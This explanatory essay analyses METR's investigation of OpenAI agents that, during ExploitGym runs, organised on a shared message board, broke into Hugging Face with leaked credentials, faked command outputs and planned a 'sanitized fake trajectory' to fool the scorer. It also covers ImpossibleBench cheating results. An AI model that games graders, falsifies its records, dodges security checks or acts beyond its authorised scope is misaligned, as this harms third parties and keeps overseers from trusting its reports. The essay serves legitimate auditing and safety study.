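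OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its exercise was impossible left a note there asking for ideas. Other agents found the note and began to leave their own. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise. They could have submitted it and passed, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check that they had used the specified flaw. OpenAI had set up no such check, but the agents spent the next days trying to get around it. Some tried to swap their target programs for easier ones, while others tried to falsify the records of their runs or interfere with the grading.

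The agents were interested in Hugging Face because it hosted records of other agents' runs on similar exercises. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the internet. The next morning it extracted private data from a Hugging Face server, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own commands there. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to help. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined in, and about 700 took part overall. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

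The attack on Hugging Face had no top-level agent. OpenAI had started the agents separately, and they organised themselves. Before any outsider had read the transcripts, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted one person asking whether "the top-level agent" had known about the hacking or its subagents had drifted from its values. The busiest early coordinator, which sent roughly 10% of the assignments on the board, did not lead the attack, but it knew about it and handed out some of the work.

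### What was the attack for?

In July, the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the model had broken into Hugging Face "so it could cheat on the test by stealing the answers". OpenAI similarly wrote in its August technical report that the agents were looking for solutions online. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked.

METR's evidence includes an analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. AI agents read the transcripts and tagged each reason for joining, so one attacker could have several tags.

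| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure for wider use | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting a target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the top two tags. Each agent was also assigned one main motive, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. METR did not have time to check the tags closely. It also found the two motives hard to separate, because an agent might want to read another agent's run for reasons other than copying its solution.

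The order of events supports METR's conclusion without relying on the tags. The agents could already calculate the flags, so a list of answers would have added little, and many were confident that their exercise had no proper solution to steal. They thought they still needed a way to make it look as though they had earned the flag honestly.

This difference matters when judging intent. An agent that searches for a published solution may think it is doing resourceful research, but one that studies the scorer to get a fake solution past it can hardly believe that the evaluator would approve.

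If the agents had known that the calculated flag was enough to pass, most would have had little reason to study the scorer, let alone break into another company to do so. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, those agents therefore intended to pass, and intended the break-in as a step towards passing. This holds even though they were wrong about the scorer.

Harm to Hugging Face looks more like a side effect the agents could foresee than their goal. One agent obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to do either because of the ethical risks, but it kept using stolen credentials.

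In other projects on the board, some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, so that the rest could learn from the result. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". An agent that cared only about passing its own exercise would have refused. Many volunteers had less to lose than this suggests, because they had already seen the calculated flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them for it. But they were still trying to help others pass by a route that they thought the scorer would reject.

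### Did the agents know it was forbidden?

The agents clearly knew that they were cheating on the exercise. Their instructions named the only flaw they were allowed to exploit. The agents also warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flag, in case the scorer noticed it in their transcripts and failed them. They would have had no reason to warn anyone if they had thought the flag was a legitimate answer.

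The evidence that the agents knew the attack on Hugging Face was out of bounds is good but more limited. METR used AI classifiers to search a random sample of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood this. Agents often wrote that their own or other agents' actions were unintended, and METR found none that thought the attack was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

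The second agent stated the limit and then gave reasons for ignoring it, which is about as clear as evidence of understanding gets. But a small sample can't establish that every attacker understood the limit. If 30 transcripts contain no honest misunderstandings, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, and if only 10 transcripts were checked, it could be as high as about 26%. Among 700 attackers, 10% would be 70 agents. METR also doesn't say how many of the sampled agents wrote that the attack was out of scope, and those that didn't may or may not have known.

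One agent refused to take part. In METR's paraphrase, it worked out that another agent had probably uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and decided to stay away. The information on the board was therefore enough for an agent to recognise the attack as malicious, but very few of the agents that had doubts acted on them.

On one occasion the agents did enforce a limit. An agent found email credentials on a system that the group had broken into, and considered writing to a researcher who used Hugging Face to ask for access to a private dataset. It worried that this might count as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first one complied. Judging by its handle, the agent that vetoed the email had also found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them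 for everyone to use, so it apparently did not object to breaking into the company's servers.

This is an odd place to draw the line, but it shows that the agents could stop when they decided an action was wrong. That makes it harder to argue that they had no control over whether they continued.

The agents hardly ever thought of telling a person. METR searched all of its transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it, none of which did it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, some saw no way to do it, and some treated the message board as the proper authority. "We can notify? No user," one wrote after finding leaked secrets.

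A proper reporting channel might have helped, as it did in Gomez's experiments. But the lack of one is a weak excuse for these agents, which had found a way into another company's servers and, in one case, had working email credentials. According to METR, even the agents that said they couldn't report the problem never looked for a way to.

### What did they weigh against the attack?

Some agents deliberated in detail before acting. One had prepared a script that would interfere with the grading and send information about the grading back to the board. Shortly before it submitted its work, it estimated that using the script would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its run in more than 20%. It then deleted the script.

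Another agent had promised to join an experiment that would probably end its own chances, but hesitated. It wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that going ahead would be fair and valuable to others. It decided to keep its promise, though METR isn't sure whether it did.

In both cases, the agent was choosing how to cheat or whether to help others cheat. Neither compared cheating with the honest alternative of stopping and reporting that the exercise seemed impossible. The agent that wrote "We should continue" came closer, because it considered the limit before dismissing it.

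Many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face with much less thought. They often took whatever role was open without asking whether it would help with their own exercise, and often had no clear idea what they hoped to find. Even the agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers had only a vague plan. It thought that old logs might contain something new and that it "can help broader ecosystem". There is good evidence that some agents weighed their options carefully, but that doesn't mean all 700 did.

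### Whom did they try to deceive?

The agents worked hard to deceive the scorer. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small tests in which an agent faked the output of a command. One agent planned a "sanitized fake trajectory" that would show a proper solution and leave out the calculated flag, and wrote that "our fake could be detailed enough."

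This meets Summerfield and colleagues' strict definition of deception, although the agent was trying to deceive a scorer that it thought was another AI model. The fake would also have misled OpenAI's staff about what the agent could do, but the agent may have foreseen this without directly intending it.

Agents also often wrote about how to get past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face. In the examples METR saw, the agents mostly dealt with whatever was blocking their next step, such as a scanner that rejected files containing a password. METR found no long-term plan to hide the attack, although it isn't confident that its search would have found one.

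Attempts to deceive people were rare, and the clearest were aimed at Hugging Face. One agent proposed a malicious change to a private code repository and described it as temporary diagnostics. Another considered not posting its method on the board for a while, partly because wider use might lead to a fix. OpenAI also found little evidence that agents tried to mislead human reviewers. It describes the agents as very open in their reasoning about trying to trick the automated graders.

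The agents rarely tried to deceive people and almost never thought of alerting them. This may be because people hardly appeared in their reasoning, which was mostly about the scorer, the security checks and one another. If so, the lack of plans to deceive humans is only mildly reassuring, because the agents might have made such plans if they had expected a person to stop them.

The agents also didn't seem to worry about who might read their reasoning. METR searched for agents that tried to manipulate their written reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. It suspects this is because OpenAI tries not to train on what models write there. This makes the agents' stated plans to cheat more believable, because they had little reason to make them up in text they didn't expect the scorer to read.

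### How does OpenAI explain it?

METR's investigation did not cover how the models came to behave this way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which leaves open whether the agents knew this. The company's technical report traces the attack to reward hacking, persistence and collaboration, all of which training had encouraged.

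The report gives examples of reward hacking from training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine and used that control to change the time. Training rewarded such solutions too, which can teach a model to look for weaknesses in its environment whenever the normal tools don't work.

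OpenAI also trained the research model to be persistent. In the company's own tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 exercises (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the board. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board, perhaps because they thought of more ways to cheat or because they had more time to find the board.

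Agents had also collaborated before July. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised their own channel, and training reinforced this. In May, an agent in training left a note in the same kind of software store, asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Others began to leave notes too. The research model was trained while this earlier message board existed.

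To support its explanation, OpenAI reviewed the models' reasoning from training. Cheating became more common over the runs that contributed to the incident. In one run that helped produce the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch. Unauthorised communication did not become much more frequent in the run OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

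This is good evidence that the behaviour grew during training, but weaker evidence about what caused it, because OpenAI selected the runs after the attack and many things change as a model trains. METR did not check the report's claims.

### Can a trained habit also be a choice?

A trained habit rules out a deliberate choice only if it works like a reflex, which carries on even when it no longer helps. The agents on the board changed their methods when they learned something new. They tried several unrelated ways to beat the scorer, and hundreds of them switched to Hugging Face within hours of the first success there. The busiest early coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack after other agents found no link between Hugging Face's systems and the exercises. (Its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.)

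Training seems to have given these agents a tendency to look for partners and for a way round any obstacle. This tendency affects which options occur to an agent and how attractive they seem, but the agent still has to work out what to do in a new situation. The agent that started the July board took about seven hours to get from its first successful test of the store to its first message. It wrote "Could communicate via cache names!" as if the idea were new. Training may explain why the idea occurred to it, but the agent still had to recognise that it would work and decide to use it.

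Habit better explains why some agents joined the attack without much thought. It also fits the agents' focus on the scorer, since an automated grader usually determines a model's reward in training.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into off-limits infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. With the harness and instructions that Codex customers get, which encourage the model to stay within bounds, it did so less than 1% as often as with the simpler prompts used for research. This finding is preliminary, the harness changed along with the prompt, and OpenAI doesn't name the model. But the result resembles AISI's finding that Astra attacked outside targets far less often under clearer instructions.

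Such a large drop would be surprising if the behaviour were a reflex, or if the model were determined to cheat no matter what. But some of the agents in July wrote down the limit before they crossed it, so the drop doesn't show that they had misunderstood the rules. A reminder can also work by making an agent give more weight to a limit it already knows.

An auditor can therefore accept OpenAI's account of where the behaviour came from and still find that particular agents acted on purpose. That account is most useful for deciding how to change the training, while predicting what the agents would do with the same access elsewhere depends more on what they knew and wanted.

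### How far does a charitable reading go?

In the agents' defence, OpenAI had asked them to hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work, given many of them impossible exercises, and trained them to persist and to cooperate with other agents. When they reached the board, they found a large project already under way, with assignments, deadlines and rules. They had no user to ask, but some asked for permission on the board and obeyed vetoes there. METR thinks the agents may have taken the board's requests as instructions. If so, they were like new employees who assume that someone in charge has approved the project they are joining.

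Several facts count against this defence. The agent that started the board also prompted the search for Hugging Face credentials, and METR reports no order from anyone else to do this. Only 25 of the 100 agents tagged in the busiest hour seemed to be acting on an assignment. Approval on the board could also be nearly meaningless. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when nobody answered.

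It also seems unlikely that the agents thought Hugging Face was part of the exercise. The one that found leaked secrets called them "a massive real HF security breach artifact", and the one with the email credentials worried about contacting a "real researcher". These are only two agents, but METR also did not find any that thought the attack was intended.

The attempts to deceive the scorer are the biggest problem for the defence, because an agent that thinks the evaluator has approved its method has no reason to fake a record of a different one. METR may even have judged the agents too favourably, because it relied on other AI agents to read most of the transcripts and found that these readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

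The defence is most convincing for an agent that arrived late, received an assignment and never mentioned the limits of its task. Such an agent took part deliberately, but it may not have known that the attack was forbidden. If an agent wrote that the attack was out of scope and then joined it to help beat the scorer, the defence fails, because that agent knowingly exploited its environment. METR's evidence makes it likely that many of the 700 attackers did this, but it doesn't establish how many.

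## Are the records complete, unaltered and correctly read?

Any count of the attackers that knew they were breaking the rules depends on which transcripts METR had, whether the agents had altered them, and how accurately its AI readers interpreted them.

### Which transcripts did METR have?

METR started with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI added about 200 more during the first visit. OpenAI later said it had picked these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or the vulnerabilities the agents used.

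Transcripts selected by searching for signs of intrusion help investigators reconstruct a break-in, but they give misleading rates. Suppose 1,000 agents use a message board and 600 of them join an attack. The search finds 270 of the attackers and 15 of the other agents. Attackers then make up about 95% of the agents in the 285 selected transcripts, although their true share is 60%. The search is also more likely to find attackers that did a lot than those that helped briefly, and the two groups may have had different reasons for taking part.

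To find out how much was missing, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could match only three to a transcript. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and matched six. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and could match 25% of them. The first set therefore held only a minority of the relevant activity, probably 25% to 30%.

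For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search and supplied 1,196 transcripts. The search selected every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July that contained both the board's location and the two letters agents used to begin their messages. The research model produced 1,074 of these runs and GPT-5.6 Sol produced the other 122. This set partly overlapped with the first, and together they contained about 1,300 transcripts.

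The new search didn't depend on whether an agent had attacked anyone, so it allows a fairer estimate of how many board users joined the attack. About 700 of roughly 1,200 did, or 58%. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. If there were at least 20,000, the attackers made up no more than 3.5% of them. The 58% applies only to agents that had found the others, and is far too high as an estimate of how often an agent in this test attacked another company.

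### Tracing 100 messages

METR repeated its check on the larger set with 100 new random messages. Its AI readers traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and another six to an agent, but not to a particular action. They couldn't find the author of the remaining one. (METR's detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so it may have counted one message twice.)

Some of the six messages were sent after their author's transcript broke off. Two came from an agent whose container had reset, which returned the agent to an earlier state and removed its recent activity from the transcript. The agent later found its own messages and wrote that it didn't remember sending them.

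METR concludes that the agents in its dataset wrote well over 95% of the board's messages, and that the transcripts capture a little over 90% of the activity there. With a sample of 100 messages, the 95% interval is about 86% to 97% for the share traced to an exact action, and just under 95% to almost 100% for the share traced to an agent. The claim of "well over 95%" is therefore slightly stronger than the sample alone supports. A separate estimate that 3–4% of the activity was lost to resets is consistent with the result.

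This check starts from messages, so it can't reveal an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting. It also misses conversations held elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the messages that agents exchanged through the software store. METR found this plausible but didn't examine it closely. Agents also passed each other files through outside services.

The missing 10% would hardly change a count of attackers, but some of it comes from the ends of runs, which matter a lot for judging intent. An agent that has prepared a fake solution may submit it, drop it or admit that the task was impossible. METR didn't study closely which of these the agents did. Many of the most important agents had stopped suddenly on 12 July, and some transcripts lacked their endings.

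The records also have a gap before July. METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI moved to a fresh installation of the software store. OpenAI told METR that the move erased the messages on an earlier board, but says in its technical report that it preserved the old installation's storage. Both statements can be true if the preserved storage didn't include the messages. An auditor would still want to look for them there, because they might show how much of July's cooperation the agents had already practised.

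### Records that the agents altered

METR found 96 transcripts (about 7%) with faked outputs, but its search missed several others, including one by the agent that started the board. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests.

METR looked for subtler or longer falsifications and found none. It argues that these crude tests are so far from a forgery that leaves no trace that it would expect to have seen some attempts in between. This is reasonable, but the agents were trying to produce a record that a reader would accept as genuine. If one had succeeded, its transcript might look like an honest run. METR says it can't rule out that this happened.

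Falsified output is a particular problem because auditors normally trust a program's output more than the model's account of it. In these runs, the model's reasoning was sometimes better evidence, since agents wrote openly about their tests and reacted with excitement when one worked. An auditor with only the commands and outputs could not have checked them against that reasoning.

How well the records were protected depended on where the system stored them. Many agents edited or deleted log files inside their own containers, but this didn't affect the transcripts that METR read, because OpenAI's system recorded those separately. The board was less protected. METR saw agents try and fail to delete messages, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the servers the board ran on, and OpenAI didn't copy it until 20 July. METR thinks the agents probably didn't alter the board,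 since they had little reason to, but METR had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

Evaluators should therefore send logs to a system that the agent can't reach, and send them during the run. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat the tools that record AI behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. But secure storage doesn't help if the information was already false when it arrived, for example because a program inside the sandbox reported a fake result. To catch that, an auditor needs records from machines that the agent didn't control.

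*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's forensic summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company's staff recovered the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, then compared them with its own platform logs. The recovered logs are open to the same doubt as OpenAI's transcripts, because the agents had full control of that machine. The platform logs are better evidence, although the agents eventually got deep into Hugging Face's systems too.

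If a transcript shows an agent requesting a file and Hugging Face's server recorded the same request at the same moment, the request almost certainly happened. If the server recorded a request that appears in no transcript, the records are incomplete or false. This comparison needs accurate times, but the transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened. METR estimated those times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the estimates had a median error of 12 seconds and a maximum error of about nine hours.

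The transcripts match Hugging Face's account of when it shut the agents out, and METR relied on the company's timeline for some technical details. METR doesn't report matching the 17,600 actions to its transcripts one by one. That would have been a good way to look for the subtle falsifications it couldn't rule out.

Outside logs contain much less evidence of why the agents acted. The summary that Schneier quotes refers to "the agent" throughout and treats the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal test solutions, but METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded otherwise.

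### When an AI model reads the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. METR had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers, do most of the reading. The agents used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour, but had little time to use the results of some, including the final search for attempts to evade security checks.

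The AI readers made mistakes that METR didn't notice for some time. One omitted a large amount of data from an early chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The first search for deception missed the falsified outputs, which METR found only on its third visit. The search for agents that had considered alerting a person returned ten cases, three to six of which were real.

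People misread the evidence too. METR at first thought "PHASEONE", part of an agent's name, referred to a stage of a group project. On 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious traffic. According to OpenAI's report, staff traced the traffic to agents using the software store as a message board, and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

The AI readers' bias in favor of the agents affected how they described the code change that one agent had passed off to Hugging Face as temporary diagnostics. The first reader never said plainly in its summary that the change was malicious and deceptive. A second reader, which METR asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change and perhaps the repository's owner had too. METR saw no sign that either reader was lying, but isn't confident that it would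 have noticed if one had been.

This bias weakens some of METR's findings and strengthens others. METR found little evidence that agents tried to deceive people, but a charitable reader could easily have missed it. METR also found no agent that believed the attack was part of the task. A charitable reader would probably have reported such an innocent explanation if there had been one, so this finding is somewhat better evidence that these agents knew the attack was unauthorised.

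The results also depended on what the readers had to look for. A strict definition gave the figure of 20% for agents interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, using looser criteria that included some other ways of interfering with the scorer. In a set of 1,300 agents, 20% is 260 and 50% is 650. METR thinks the strict figure is too low. Another classifier was so poor at separating plans to alter transcripts from plans to trick the scorer directly that METR merged the two categories. An auditor would need to keep them separate to find out whom the agents meant to deceive, and how.

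A model from another developer might be less biased in favour of the model being audited. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help decipher the attackers' commands. METR doesn't say whether OpenAI would have let it use another company's model on the transcripts.

A second reader would also help measure how many cases the first one misses. If the second finds 50 transcripts with falsified output and the first had found 40 of them, this suggests that the first reader catches about 80% of cases. The estimate will be too high if both readers miss the same subtle cases, so people should also read a random sample closely themselves.

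### How much does "none found" rule out?

METR reports looking for several things and finding none of them. How much this rules out depends on how many transcripts it searched and how reliably.

If a share p of all transcripts contain some behaviour, the chance that none of n randomly chosen transcripts contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with finding none, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

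p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

A reader that catches only a share s of the cases flags a random transcript with probability sp, so we must divide the limit by s, which doubles it if the reader catches half of the cases.

| Transcripts searched, none found | Reader catches every case | Reader catches half | Reader catches one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% | No limit |
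| 30 | 9.5% | 19% | 95% |
| 285 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 10% |
| 1,300 | 0.23% | 0.46% | 2.3% |

These limits assume random sampling. METR took the 10 to 30 transcripts it searched for honest misunderstandings from the 285 that OpenAI had selected for signs of intrusion, so the limits of 26% and 9.5% apply to those 285 and not to all 700 attackers. An agent that joined late and did little was less likely to be selected, and may also have been more likely to misunderstand what it was joining.

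The search for agents that doctored their own reasoning covered all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, so there is no sampling error in conclusions about those runs alone. If a perfect reader had found no cases, that would have shown there were none. A reader with an independent 50% chance of catching each case would miss four out of four cases about 6% of the time and five out of five about 3% of the time, so up to four cases could plausibly have gone unnoticed.

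The 0.23% limit is too low for predicting what the same models would do in future runs, even with a perfect reader. It is calculated as if the runs were 1,300 separate trials, but these agents read the same messages and copied one another's methods. If one of them had suggested a way to doctor their reasoning, hundreds might have tried it, so for behaviour that spreads this way, the whole week is closer to a single trial.

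### Was the investigation independent?

OpenAI had first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. It agreed on seven questions with them, including one it had requested, and set the period to be covered as 26 June to 13 July. The agreement did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also did not cover the days after 13 July, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems.

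OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private version contained more than 100 verbatim passages of reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published report to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. A paraphrase may not preserve how firmly an agent stated a rule or a doubt, which makes intent harder to judge. METR says that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also changed the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

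Critics argue that this should not be called an independent investigation. OpenAI chose the period, controlled the data, could cut the text and will decide whether to invite METR next time. They think the company gets credit for openness without facing real scrutiny. One critic wants outsiders to have the access and editorial freedom that air-crash investigators have in the United States. Another thinks METR should have withdrawn, or protested publicly, when it learned that agents had begun to coordinate before the runs it could study.

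METR concedes part of this. It writes that it needs good relationships with AI companies and knew its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. It says these concerns affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its substantive claims. METR also praises OpenAI for inviting the investigators back twice, sharing unredacted transcripts and letting them question staff. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting the investigators' AI readers process ten times as much text per minute as before.

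METR was able to challenge the transcripts OpenAI gave it, which is an important point in its favor. Its own check showed that the first set was incomplete. It said so in a draft, and OpenAI then supplied a much better set. The critics' case is stronger on scope, because a company that can rule out a question has no need to redact the answer. METR's admission is also a reason to give its praise of OpenAI less weight than its counts and quotations.

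OpenAI's own report, published the same day, is only limited confirmation because it drew on METR's and Redwood's work. The two accounts also differ in places. OpenAI writes that an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while METR mentions two working ones. The two figures may cover different things, such as all the credentials the agent found and those it had tested.

The terms were somewhat better than in an earlier case. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. In 2026, OpenAI had a stated right to redact non-public information, and METR could tell readers where OpenAI had done so.

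The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises METR's proposal for such investigations, made in July 2026, shortly before this one began. Companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. The researchers would ask what motives lay behind the behaviour, how training had produced them and whether the company's planned remedies would work.

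| What METR proposed in July | What it had in August |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the main research model |
| Complete transcripts or the original environments | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
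| Ideally, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

According to The Decoder, METR also accepted that a narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner. The August report fits that description.

All of this access was voluntary. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August to ask for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general then issued a subpoena. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over records it would prefer not to share, but whoever receives them will still have to work out what is missing and find a reliable way to read millions of words of transcripts.

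## How does the design of a benchmark change the verdict?

Even a careful reader with complete records may not be able to tell deliberate exploitation from confusion. If the evaluator set an impossible task, or never stated what was off limits, the transcript can fit several explanations. Evaluators make these choices before the first run, and the choices affect both how often agents cheat and how strong the evidence of intent is in each case.

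### Impossible by accident

ExploitGym is the benchmark OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face. In each task, an agent must turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks, of which 520 use ordinary programs, 185 use the software that runs JavaScript in Chromium-based browsers, and 193 use the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Triggering the flaw may only crash the program. To succeed, the agent must gain enough control to read a flag that no legitimate request can reach.

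The benchmark scores each attempt in two stages. A program first checks the flag. An AI judge then reads the transcript and the attack code to decide whether the agent used the specified flaw, since real software often has several. Two of the benchmark's designers labelled 58 runs to test the judges. GPT-5.5's verdicts matched their labels on all 58, while Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted two attacks that used unrelated flaws.

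The second stage makes a large difference. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 through the specified flaw. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, 157 of them through the specified flaw. The two models are almost equal on flags alone, but Mythos Preview is about 30% ahead after the judges' rulings. When agents used a different flaw, it was more often because they came across a more useful one while studying the specified one. Less often, they decided the specified flaw was useless and looked for another.

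Wang and colleagues treat these detours as a sign of skill. Whether they are also cheating depends on the agent's instructions. In OpenAI's runs, an agent that switched flaws was breaking a stated rule, but an agent given no such rule may have been resourceful.

The designers don't have a working attack for every task, and a real flaw doesn't always give an attacker a way to reach the flag. METR reports that the designers estimate 30–40% of the targets, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, are impossible to exploit as intended. But OpenAI's own tests had left only 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. If both figures are right, models must have "solved" at least 70 impossible tasks some other way. This would fit METR's understanding that OpenAI did not run the judge.

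Nobody had a list of the impossible tasks, so it was also hard to judge an agent that gave up. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. Opus 4.7 averaged 14 minutes per task and solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 averaged 67 minutes and solved 15. Some of the early stops may have been correct, but the benchmark gives an agent that stops the same credit whether or not the task was possible.

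OpenAI's runs were also on a larger scale than the published experiment. Wang and colleagues gave each agent two hours and a network connection that allowed little beyond installing software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents together, some with budgets for several days. METR thinks these conditions contributed to what followed. An agent with an impossible task runs out of legitimate approaches and keeps searching. Because the targets are existing programs, it often considers downloading another version or looking for a published attack. That led agents to the software store where they found one another.

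The agent that started the main message board posted its first message about seven hours after it discovered that it could write to the store, so a two-hour limit would have ended its run before it posted anything. The agents then took on different roles because their budgets were unequal. The board's founder handed its research to the busiest early coordinator, which had the same task and a much larger budget. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own runs.

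All this helps explain why the agents looked for other routes, but it doesn't suggest that those routes were permitted. In the founder's case, the impossible task strengthens the finding of intent. The founder had worked out that its target program discards the flawed code's output, so no attack through that flaw could reach the flag. Knowing this, it could not have believed that a later pass would be honest.

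### Impossible by design

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues deliberately alter the tests of existing coding tasks so that a correct solution fails. In one version, they change a single expected answer, so if a function should return 4, the altered test might require 5. In the other version, they keep the original test and add a copy with a different expected answer, so the added test contradicts both the original test and the instructions.

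ImpossibleBench uses 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 short programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Checks on the SWE-bench tasks confirmed that neither the project's original fix nor an empty submission could pass the altered tests. The same checks weren't possible for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

A pass is therefore supposed to prove that the agent departed from the instructions. How often that happens depends heavily on the set-up, as GPT-5's results show.

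| Tasks | Set-up | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one altered answer | Strict prompt | 76% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Strict prompt | 54% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Looser prompt | 66% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | An option to stop and ask for help | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one altered answer | Strict prompt | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | Looser prompt | 92% |
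| LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | Strict prompt | 1% |

On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks with the strict prompt, o3 cheated in 49% of cases and Claude Opus 4.1 in 50%. The option to stop reduced o3's rate to 12% but had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Giving agents several attempts, with feedback after each failure, raised the average cheating rate across models from 33% to 38%. It also raised their pass rate on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, so an evaluator who wants to see a model's full ability may have to accept more cheating.

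The wording of the prompt affects both how often agents cheat and what their cheating shows about intent. All the prompts banned changes to the tests. The loosest also told agents to pass every test, which was impossible without violating the specification, so an agent that wrote code to fit a faulty test was arguably following instructions. The strict prompt told agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and not to write code to fit it. o3 still cheated on 33% of the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks under the strict prompt. Those runs are much better evidence that it knew it was breaking a rule than runs under the loosest prompt.

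Some passes leave little doubt about the agent's intent, because it is hard to see how an honest misunderstanding could produce them. In one, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so it matched two different expected answers at once. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter so that the program would answer the same request differently the second time.

Other passes are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1 had to update the web framework Django to use the new names for two database settings. The altered test required that the old name take priority when both were present. Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility, a common concern in real projects. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. Claude Opus 4, acting as the monitor, accepted the explanation.

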